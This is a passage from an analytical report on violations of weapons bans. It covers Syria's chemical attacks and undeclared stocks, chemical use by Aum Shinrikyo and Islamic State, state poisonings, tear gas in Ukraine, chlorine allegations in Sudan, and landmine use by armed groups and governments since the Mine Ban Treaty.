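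| OPCW fact-finding mission | About 20 | Chemical use confirmed or likely, by any attacker |
| Rights groups, cited by Arab News | Well over 200 | Documented attacks under the Assad government |
| Global Public Policy Institute, 2019 | 336 | Attacks its researchers judged credible, by any attacker |

The highest figure comes from *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. They examined 498 reported incidents and accepted 336. They attributed about 98 per cent of these to the government and its allies, and the rest to Islamic State. About 90 per cent of the 336, or roughly 300 attacks, happened after Ghouta.

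The official total is lower mainly because few cases got through every stage. The fact-finding mission examined just over 70 allegations and often had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, which does not mean that no attack happened. Each case it confirmed needed a second investigation to name the attacker, and Russia closed one of the two bodies able to do this. These investigations are also slow, and the finding on Kafr Zeita came more than nine years after the attack.

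The count also depends on which chemical was used. Sarin breaks down into distinctive substances that laboratories can find in blood and soil. Chlorine disperses quickly and often leaves only ordinary salts, so a small chlorine attack in a besieged town may leave little evidence beyond videos, cylinders and witness accounts. Schneider and Lütkefend accepted such evidence when enough of it agreed. This probably makes their total closer to the truth, but it also allows more errors, because some of their sources supported the opposition and the researchers could not visit most sites.

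If their figures are right, the two bodies responsible for assigning blame named the government in only 10 of its roughly 330 attacks, or about 3 per cent. Investigators knew of many incidents that they never formally pursued, so this is not a detection rate. But a leakage rate based on the official total would still be far too low.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. Between March 2025 and May 2026 its teams visited more than 20 locations. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents.

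Evidence has disappeared even under a cooperative government. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and somebody had emptied more than a dozen large storage containers for precursors. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from the cylinders. The Syrian army opened an investigation, which had not finished by May.

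The OPCW withdrew its search team on 17 March 2026 because of the regional fighting that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Israel had bombed suspected stocks soon after Assad fell, to keep them from what its foreign minister called "radicals". *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, who blamed the Israeli strikes for making the remaining weapons harder to find. He did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be 100 per cent accurate.

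In May 2026, inspectors made the most important discovery so far when they found dozens of bombs and rockets, separately stored chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. The bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026).

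Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, gives a more specific list that includes more than 70 munitions, sarin precursors, mixing equipment, and hexamine, an additive that investigators had treated as a signature of Syrian sarin. He calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's May report was more cautious because laboratories were still analysing the chemicals. In June, however, Syria amended its declaration to include another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. Forgotten old casings would not explain all of this, so deliberate concealment is by far the most likely explanation.

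Russia did not accept that conclusion. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that at the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". The bombs undermine Syria's repeated claim that it had declared everything, and they add to the earlier evidence from the filler caps and the precursor, but they do not by themselves prove who dropped one on Khan Shaykhun.

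The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Under the original terms, Syria first had to meet all three demands made in 2020, and in May it had met none. But in November 2025 the members had let the council decide on the basis of progress instead. That change was reasonable because the government that refused the demands no longer existed and its successor needed time to find out what it had inherited. Even so, Syria regained its vote without a complete declaration.

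In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. The bombs were empty and belonged to Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. In the United Nations' transcript of the Security Council's September meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American delegate describes the weapons due for destruction as empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. Destroying the casings kept anyone from filling them but removed no poison. Syria's ambassador was therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, when he told the same meeting that Syria had begun to destroy "chemical materials".

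The convention's members met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. Sabrina Dallafior, who became head of the OPCW that year, told them that inspectors had identified more equipment in early November, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. On the opening day, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The news agency's account of Dallafior's speech the next day mentions the 42 bombs but no missile, so for now the Syrian government is the only source for the claim.

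The OPCW may also run short of money for the searches. It was missing a quarter of its annual $91 million budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that Dallafior planned to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria. As of May, the OPCW had not yet visited most of the suspected locations.

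### Whether the 2013 deal succeeded

The first argument for the deal is that inspectors removed the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country at war in under a year, which air strikes could not have done safely. Without the deal, a much larger arsenal could have fallen to looters or armed groups when Islamic State captured large parts of eastern Syria in the summer of 2014, or when the state collapsed in December 2024. The discoveries of 2026 are also small compared with what Syria gave up, although finds at the unvisited sites could change this.

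The death toll gives some support to this view. The Syrian Network for Human Rights attributes about 1,500 deaths to the government's chemical attacks during the whole war, 1,144 of them at Ghouta. By its count, all the other attacks, including some before Syria joined the ban, killed fewer than 400 people. Syria never again used nerve agent on the scale of Ghouta. Losing most of its sarin ingredients probably contributed to that, but fear of American retaliation may have too, and the figures don't show how much each mattered.

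The argument against the deal is that it did not end chemical attacks, as it was meant to. Schneider and Lütkefend count 336 attacks, roughly 300 of them after Ghouta. Syria gave up weapons that it could partly do without and switched to chlorine, a cheap way to frighten people out of shelters and besieged towns. Joining the ban also let Assad's government avoid the threatened air strikes while keeping some of its capacity to make sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto action in the Security Council, and the OPCW's harshest penalty was to take away Syria's vote.

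The effect of military strikes is hard to judge. The United States bombed Syria after the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, but the chlorine attack on Douma followed a year later. It bombed again after Douma, with Britain and France, and the OPCW has not attributed any later attack to the Syrian government. The second strikes may have deterred Assad, but by then he had also retaken most of the besieged towns and had less reason to use gas.

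The deal therefore did much more to remove Syria's stockpile than to prevent attacks. It would probably have been worth making even if the negotiators had known Syria would cheat, because the alternative would have left all 1,300 tonnes in Assad's hands. Their worst mistake was to let the threat of force fade once the declared chemicals were gone, even though inspectors already doubted the declaration and reports of chlorine attacks had begun.

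## Chemical attacks by armed groups and by other states

Syria's government had a weapons programme and an air force. Armed groups usually have neither, and only two, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State, are known to have made a military poison in any useful quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, but its members must make the acts it bans crimes for everyone under their jurisdiction.

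### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin

Aum attacked in 1994 and 1995, before the convention took effect, so its record shows what a rich group could do when the ban was not yet in force. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* puts the cult's assets at between $300 million and $1 billion but doesn't explain the range. Even the lower figure would have paid for a large weapons programme. The cult also recruited scientists and graduate students in physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and electrical engineering.

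Aum Shinrikyo's first weapons were biological, and they failed. In 1990 members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, and in 1993 they released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the toxin was harmless and the spores injured nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult published by the Washington think tank CNAS. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said chemical weapons were easier for such a group because trained chemists can follow a known recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes practical experience.

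In November 1993 the cult began building a sarin plant in a village in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo. Japan's Ministry of Justice says the plant was nearly complete and already operating by the end of 1994. In May 1994 members put sarin on the car of a lawyer who was helping the cult's victims, and he fell ill after driving it. In June they released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring hundreds.

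On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in five Tokyo subway carriages during the morning rush hour. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Japan Today's *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (2026). Counts from the 1990s gave 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, of whom nearly 1,000 were hospitalized. The number hospitalized is probably the best guide to how many people the sarin seriously harmed.

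The cult bought its chemicals through dummy companies, and police who raided its compounds found enough ingredients for 6.5 tons of sarin, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). That much sarin would have filled about 100 of the larger rockets that hit Ghouta. But the cult's plant never worked at the planned scale, and the cult got rid of most of its sarin in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of the agent near its compound. Members then made the Tokyo batch in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The sarin was impure, and they released it so crudely that much of it never reached the air.

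Police had missed earlier warnings from neighbours, parents and former members. Within days of the subway attack, they searched the cult's compounds and found the plant, which ended the programme. Japan executed the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, in 2018.

### Islamic State's mustard and chlorine

Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014. It took over the university's laboratories, stocks of industrial chlorine and a nearby sulphur plant. UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet from the UN team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq, lists at least eight toxic substances that Islamic State scientists worked on. They tested some on prisoners and turned two of the substances into weapons.

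Islamic State began with captured chlorine, which it often added to roadside and vehicle bombs. From mid-2015 it also fired shells and rockets containing sulphur mustard that it had made itself. Chemists who had worked for the Iraqi government in the 1990s joined the group, but observers may have overrated their importance. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, notes that none of the recruits American forces killed or captured was confirmed as a senior member of Saddam Hussein's programme, and that no public evidence shows the group ever made a nerve agent.

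International investigators have attributed three mustard attacks in Syria to Islamic State. Two hit the town of Marea, on 21 August and 1 September 2015, and the third exposed two women in Umm Hawsh in September 2016, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The worst documented attack was in Iraq, where the group fired at least 27 rockets containing mustard at Taza Khurmatu, a town south of Kirkuk, on 8 March 2016. Two children died and thousands of residents sought treatment. UNITAD lists at least 12 other possible chemical attacks in Iraq.

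Unofficial counts are higher. Strack's company recorded 76 attacks from local news and social media, many of them unverified. IHS Markit's *Islamic State chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria* (2017) divides these into 28 with chlorine, 17 with mustard and 31 with an unspecified agent. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, used similar sources but excluded the weaker reports and counted about 37 attacks, at least 20 with chlorine.

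They found good evidence for only one death and 39 injuries from mustard. The death count is too low because it leaves out the two children killed at Taza Khurmatu, but even the fuller record has only a few confirmed deaths. Many more people were hurt. By December 2021, the UN team had identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks, according to the American Society of International Law.

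### How investigators ruled out state stocks

Islamic State held territory in Syria and Iraq, which had both once made mustard, so it could have looted the agent. The OPCW's identification team examined this possibility in its report on the second Marea attack (OPCW, 2024). The impurities in mustard depend on how it was made. The mustard used at Marea was made by an improvised version of a different process from the one behind Syria's declared stock and Iraq's old programme. Its impurities closely resembled those from Taza Khurmatu and Umm Hawsh, which suggested that a single producer had supplied attacks in both countries.

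The team also concluded that the shells had been fired from Islamic State territory. They had arrived along a north-south line, and guns of that calibre in the area could fire no further than 15 kilometres. Islamic State held the land for at least 17 kilometres north of the town and 18 kilometres south. The shells were ordinary artillery rounds adapted to carry liquid, whereas a state programme would normally have purpose-built ones.

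Mustard has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show that someone used a chemical weapon. That made this attribution easier than it would have been for chlorine, but the team could not establish which unit fired the shells or who gave the order.

### What ended production

American forces did much of the damage to the programme. In February 2016 they captured Suleiman Daoud al-Afari, one of its leading figures, and his interrogation gave them names and locations for air strikes. Iraqi troops cut off Mosul late that year. The last recorded chemical attack in Syria came on 8 January 2017, and 11 of the 12 later attacks recorded in Iraq were in Mosul. Strack infers that the group had no production site outside the city. He found no attacks between the city's fall in mid-2017 and October, when he was writing, although the group was still fighting for its remaining territory.

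Islamic State may also have lost interest in chemical weapons. Small drones that dropped explosives frightened troops just as effectively and were cheaper and easier to use. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley read more than 80 issues of the group's magazines and found no mention of chemical weapons, even in issues published within a week of an attack. The group did advertise its drones, and the three researchers suspect that its leaders never fully supported the chemical programme. However, the OPCW's investigators found a July 2016 letter in which the group's executive committee offered ten silver coins for using a chemical weapon, so some leaders wanted more attacks.

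### Armed groups and the Syrian state compared

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Islamic State | Syrian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Two large ones and several smaller | 37 to 76 | 10 officially attributed, about 330 in the fullest count |
| Deaths | 22 in the two large attacks | A handful confirmed | About 1,500 |
| Agent | Impure sarin | Impure mustard, industrial chlorine | Sarin from a state programme, industrial chlorine |

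The Syrian government killed far more people than both groups together, mostly at Ghouta. That attack and those on Khan Shaykhun and Douma account for all but about 220 of the roughly 1,500 deaths. The other 325 or so attacks, most of which used chlorine, killed less than one person each on average. This average is rough because the counts of deaths and attacks come from different researchers. It still suggests that a state using chlorine was not much deadlier per attack than Islamic State, and that Syria's advantage was having good nerve agent and the rockets and aircraft to deliver it. Aum's two large attacks used poor nerve agent and killed an average of 11 people each.

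### Why armed groups killed so few people

One explanation is that governments keep the ingredients out of reach. The other is that chemical weapons are hard to make and use well even with the ingredients. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, rightly concluded from the Aum case that non-state groups can make them, but both groups fell well short of what a state can do.

Controls on ingredients cannot explain that shortfall, because neither group faced any that worked. Aum bought what it needed, and Islamic State controlled a sulphur plant and the chlorine stores of several cities. Both had money, laboratories and trained staff and worked for at least a year, but they produced impure agents and delivered them badly. Outside pressure contributed to the shortfall, since Aum rushed its final batch for fear of the police and Islamic State had to hide its laboratories from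 air strikes.

The best evidence for controls comes from an earlier campaign in Iraq. Between October 2006 and June 2007 al-Qaeda in Iraq, the forerunner of Islamic State, carried out about 20 attacks with vehicle bombs that contained chlorine. One exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas, though the chlorine did not make the bombs deadlier than explosives alone. The attacks then stopped, and Binder, Quigley and Tinsley think the Iraqi government may have cut off the group's supply by suspending chlorine shipments. The suspension also left waterworks short of chlorine in a year when the country had a cholera epidemic. But the arrest of a leader, an increase in American troops and a revolt by local tribes against al-Qaeda happened at about the same time, so the effect of the shortage cannot be isolated.

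Difficulty therefore better explains why the attacks that did take place killed so few people. Controls may still explain why so few groups attacked at all. A group that gives up because it can't buy the ingredients leaves no attack to count, and the two best-documented programmes operated where controls were missing or had collapsed.

### Nerve agent assassinations in Malaysia and Britain

States have also used nerve agents against individuals. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Malaysian police sought several North Koreans who had left the country that day. In 2018 the United States formally held North Korea responsible, but North Korea denies it. North Korea never joined the convention,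 so the attack counts as use by a non-member, although it took place in a member state.

Britain has accused Russia, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, of a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed there on 4 March 2018. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the finding without naming a source. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the operation. Russia denies involvement.

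Less than six months before the poisoning, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. An assassination needs so little agent that even thorough verification of the stockpile's destruction could not have prevented the poisoning. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that inspectors monitor.

### Tear gas at the front in Ukraine

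Russian drones drop gas grenades into Ukrainian trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other weapons can hit them. The OPCW first confirmed the tear gas CS at the front in November 2024, in samples from a trench (The Kyiv Independent, *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*). It found CS again in nine samples in February 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples*, 2025) and in seven more that June (The Sun, Malaysia, *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*, 2025). It blamed neither side in any of these cases.

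The identification team that named Syria as an attacker works only on Syria. But the OPCW can lend experts to a member investigating an attack on its own territory (OPCW, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3*, 2026), and Ukraine asked for this help. The resulting report, released on 17 November 2026, covers one attack in September 2024 and was the first from such an inquiry to connect the tear gas CS to Russian forces. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that investigators say shows a grenade falling from a drone (Quell, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, 2026). Because Ukraine led the inquiry, its finding is weaker than one by the OPCW alone would be, though OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the CS. Eight days after the report's release, 34 states and the European Union called on Russia to stop (The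 Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

Ukraine counts more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022 and says about 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical care. The total is more than 40 times the fullest count for Syria, but most of these attacks used irritants that rarely kill. The monthly figures rise in spring and summer; they peaked at 894 in April 2025 and stood at about 400 in March 2026, according to UNN's *Occupiers drop grenades with dangerous chemicals from drones* (2026). Nobody outside Ukraine has checked the total, and the army often cannot identify the chemical used. This happened in 308 of 323 recorded cases in October 2024 because the army lacked enough detectors. Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World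 War, but the OPCW's published findings from the front concern only CS.

### Chlorine allegations against Sudan's army

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In 2025 the United States determined that the army had used chemical weapons the year before, and Washington has since imposed two rounds of sanctions. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States relied on its own technical analysis and sent no investigators to Sudan. The army denies the charge. The government set up a national committee to investigate, but the United States rejected it as no substitute for inspectors.

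More evidence appeared in September 2026, when the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* published investigations into an alleged programme to build chlorine bombs. allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* notes that the material came from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency, which may have its own interest in the war. Former OPCW officials who examined it found it consistent with a weapons programme. In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), one of them, Gareth Williams, said that making such bombs would be a breach in itself. Another, Lennie Phillips, found too little evidence to say whether the army had used them.

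Witness accounts provide some evidence of use. A separate team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese in Nairobi. Two described a military plane over the Al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, when the Rapid Support Forces held it, and barrel-like objects, followed by a strange smell. About 20 workers had trouble breathing. The team found the accounts credible but did not conclude that they proved a chemical attack, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). A bomb hitting a tank at an oil refinery could release many chemicals that cause the same symptoms, so only samples or munition fragments are likely to show whether chemical weapons were used. Chlorine leaves little trace, and more than two years have passed since the incident.

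Several members have formally asked Sudan for clarification under the convention, a milder step than demanding a challenge inspection. On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed that Sudan's replies lacked detail. She asked states with evidence to share it, confidentially if necessary. The same day, members chose the African states that will sit on the Executive Council from May 2027. Sudan, elected to the council in 2024, lost its place, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Until May it apparently remains on the council, which is examining the allegations against it.

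## Landmines laid by armed groups and by states since the ban

Most armed groups that tried chemical weapons made them badly, but landmines are much easier to make. Armed groups in 13 countries laid mines in the period covered by *Landmine Monitor 2026*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published on 24 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the 13 are Myanmar, Colombia, India, Pakistan and nine African countries, including Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The list is the same as a year earlier. Ten of the 13 are members of the Mine Ban Treaty and must outlaw mine-laying by anyone on their territory, but more than 50 treaty members have no adequate law against it, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Even a good law may not deter rebels who already face decades in prison.

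Nobody knows how many mines these groups lay. The campaign's researchers make a single finding for most of the African countries together, because incidents seem sporadic, few people report them, and outsiders cannot reach the sites to check.

### Why armed groups make their own mines

Before the ban, armed groups could get factory-made mines from foreign governments, arms dealers or captured depots. That supply shrank in the 1990s. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, other large exporters followed, and open trade had almost ended by the time the treaty took effect. Treaty members then destroyed stocks that might otherwise have reached armed groups.

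Most groups now build mines from materials that farmers, miners and householders buy legally. Restricting these materials hurts ordinary users, just as Iraq's suspension of chlorine shipments left its waterworks short. Mines also take much less skill to make than nerve agents. Impure sarin may harm few people, but a crude mine can still maim whoever steps on it, and it can be used without an aircraft or rocket.

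Armed groups have made improvised mines in recent years in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings*, 2025). Improvised mines killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025 (Arab News, 2026), more than any other type of device. That was 26 per cent fewer than the 2,077 in 2024, but part of the drop may be because nobody identified the device in some incidents.

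Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, by contrast, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the highest number since 2011. The end of the legal trade therefore did little to restrain armies with their own factories or stockpiles. It changed what armed groups use, but many kept laying mines.

### Myanmar, where both sides lay mines

Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 1,891 people in Myanmar in 2025, more than in any other country for the third year running. The army, which makes its own mines, has laid them every year since the first *Landmine Monitor* appeared in 1999, and it laid more in 2024 and 2025 than before. Its soldiers also force civilians to walk ahead of them as "guides" to set off any mines, according to Counter-IED Report's *Myanmar*, which reprints a humanitarian summary.

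The army's opponents also make and lay mines. They include the People's Defence Forces, which formed after the 2021 military coup, and the older armies of several ethnic minorities. Mizzima Business Weekly's *Myanmar Records World's Highest Landmine Casualties as Conflict Intensifies* (2026) attributes two-thirds of the 2,029 casualties in 2024 to antipersonnel mines. Almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination.

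The treaty binds neither side, and each side's use of mines gives the other a reason to continue. An armed group that gave up mines would lose a cheap way to protect its villages and camps from an army that keeps using them. This may explain why the Karen National Union, one of the oldest ethnic movements, signed pledges in 2013 to protect children and prevent sexual violence, but not the equivalent pledge on mines. A few smaller groups have signed the mine pledge, including the Chin National Front in 2006.

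### Colombia, whose government joined the ban

Colombia ratified the treaty in 2000 and destroyed its army's stockpile by 2004, but mines kept injuring people there. Most were home-made, and left-wing guerrillas had laid many of them. The FARC, the largest guerrilla army, and the smaller ELN used them to slow the army and protect camps and coca fields. Joining the treaty did not stop this, and annual casualties reached about 1,200 in the mid-2000s.

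Landmine casualties in Colombia fell below 100 a year in 2016 and 2017, mainly because there was less fighting. In 2015 the government and the FARC agreed to clear mines together while they were still negotiating. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 and handed in its weapons the next year. During a ceasefire from October 2017 to January 2018, the ELN also promised not to lay mines that would endanger civilians, but it resumed attacks when the ceasefire ended.

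Other groups then moved into areas the FARC had left. The ELN, former FARC units that rejected or abandoned the peace deal, and drug-trafficking organisations operate there. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) puts Colombia's casualties in 2025 at 136, about 11 per cent of the level in the worst years. This is a rough guide to current mine use, since some of the victims probably stepped on mines laid years earlier.

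### What works on groups that cannot sign

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, asks armed groups to sign a deed of commitment. Leaders who sign promise that their group will never use, make, stockpile or pass on antipersonnel mines, including home-made ones that a victim can trigger. They also agree to help with clearance and to let Geneva Call check their conduct. The government of the canton of Geneva keeps the signed document. About 50 groups have signed.

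The best evidence of compliance comes from the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara. Western Sahara cannot join the treaty because it has no official representation at the United Nations. The Polisario signed Geneva Call's deed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. In Sudan, the southern rebels signed in 2001 and the government ratified the treaty two years later, when it no longer faced an enemy that claimed a right to use mines. After South Sudan became independent in 2011, the former rebels joined the treaty as its government.

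Other cases are much harder to judge. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought the Turkish state for decades, signed the deed in 2006, but Turkey continued to accuse it of laying mines. The PKK said its fighters set off their devices by remote control, which the deed allows. In 2009 a mine explosion killed seven Turkish soldiers near the Iraqi border. Officials at first blamed the PKK, but prosecutors later charged one of the army's own generals over the mines. Geneva Call often cannot settle such disputes because it depends on access that governments may refuse.

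The list of signatories may also make the deed look more effective than it is. Groups that want recognition as a future government have the most to gain from signing, and some of them may have been ready to give up mines anyway. The jihadist groups in the Sahel do not seek that recognition, and the ELN has not signed. The deed can still help a group that has decided to stop using mines by giving its leaders a signed commitment to show their commanders and outsiders.

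Armed groups that rely on villagers for food, recruits and information have another reason to stop laying mines, since they can lose that support if the mines injure villagers or close off their fields. This matters less where fighters can take what they need by force or where an enemy threatens the same villages, as in Myanmar. Colombia's record suggests that ending the fighting reduces mine use more than a deed of commitment or public disapproval does, though mine-laying resumed there when some of the fighting did.

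### Use by states outside the treaty

*Landmine Monitor 2026* found new landmine use by five governments. Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea are outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and Ukraine is a member.

Russia has laid by far the most landmines since the ban. Its forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since the full-scale invasion in February 2022, and some were made as recently as 2021. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls this the most widespread use in decades. Russian units also scatter mines from drones. Human Rights Watch verified footage of small plastic mines falling on residential areas of Kherson, and a resident said some came in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise.

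Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid mines only in border areas. Reports indicate that Iran's Revolutionary Guards laid them along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that North Korea did so near South Korea and China. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on Russia because it comes from media reports and, for North Korea, from the South Korean authorities.

The United States may also have used mines. Bellingcat, a research group based in the Netherlands, identified what appeared to be American mines dropped by aircraft in Iran in March 2026. The White House refused to comment. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the campaign's finding of possible use of anti-vehicle mines. The treaty does not cover these mines, so this case would count as leakage only if evidence emerged that the aircraft had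 also dropped antipersonnel mines.

### The dispute between Thailand and Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia both belong to the treaty. On 16 July 2025 a mine injured Thai soldiers on a patrol route near their shared border, and on 23 July another blew off a soldier's leg. Four days of fighting followed. Thailand accused Cambodian forces of recently laying mines of a Soviet design that Thailand neither uses nor stockpiles. Cambodia, which had hosted the treaty's review conference eight months earlier, replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border.

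A British mine expert who studied photographs from the Thai military and Reuters judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. The claim that they were old is plausible in principle, because armies mined this border heavily during Cambodia's civil wars, but he did not believe that floodwater could have cleaned old mines and then buried them neatly again.

Thailand used a treaty procedure to ask Cambodia for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia answered in October 2025, but that did not settle the matter. *Landmine Monitor 2026* still attributes mine use on this border only to "unconfirmed actors". The treaty has no standing inspectors who could have examined the sites soon after the blasts, and the two governments disagree about which country the mines were in.

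### Ukraine's use, production and attempted suspension

Ukraine destroyed more than 3.4 million antipersonnel mines between 1999 and 2020 and still has nearly as many, though the treaty required it to finish destroying its stockpile by June 2010. In 2022 rockets scattered small Soviet-made mines around the city of Izium, which Russian troops then held, and caused at least 11 civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission of inquiry each found evidence that Ukrainian forces were responsible. Ukraine promised in 2023 to examine the matter and was still investigating two years later.

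In November and December 2024 the United States announced transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, apparently abandoning the export moratorium it had kept since 1992. By January 2025 Ukrainian soldiers were posting pictures of American artillery shells that each hold 36 mines. Ukraine violated the Mine Ban Treaty by accepting the mines, but the United States did not violate it by sending them, because it is not a member.

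Ukrainians also began to make their own mines, so a state with an arms industry has adopted some of the methods of armed groups. A *Le Monde* report of April 2025 described a unit on the southern front that produced mines for drones to drop. Another type, which Russian soldiers call the "soap dish", is 3D-printed. In March 2024 a post on social media offered metal-cased mines for about $2.50 each in orders of 1,000. At that price, small workshops can supply an army without a large factory that outsiders might detect.

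*Landmine Monitor 2025* cited "increasing indications" of Ukrainian use but could not judge its scale. The 2026 edition, as quoted in The National (2026), found that Ukraine has used and produced mines in violation of the treaty. Much of the evidence is soldiers' own videos, and for many of these the researchers could not confirm where the drones had dropped the mines. Human Rights Watch staff help edit *Landmine Monitor*, so the two organisations' findings on Ukraine are not independent. But the evidence comes from several Ukrainian units as well as from Russian channels, so there is little doubt that Ukraine uses these mines.

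Ukraine notified the United Nations of its wartime suspension of the mine ban treaty on 18 July 2025. Its legal argument rests on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw from or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says that when it joined the ban it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It argues that Russia's invasion removed the basis on which it had accepted the ban.

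The campaign's researchers make three objections. The first is that the mine ban forbids these weapons "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and bars a state at war from withdrawing. The second is that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances argument during armed conflict. The third is that Ukraine knew the treaty applied in every war, whoever started it, and so had accepted the ban even if it was invaded.

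The objection based on Article 73 is the weakest, because that article leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties and does not forbid states from invoking a change of circumstances. The other two are much stronger. Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and governments wrote the mine ban to apply in war. Ukraine also stayed in the mine ban for 11 years after Russia first broke the Budapest promises by seizing Crimea in 2014.

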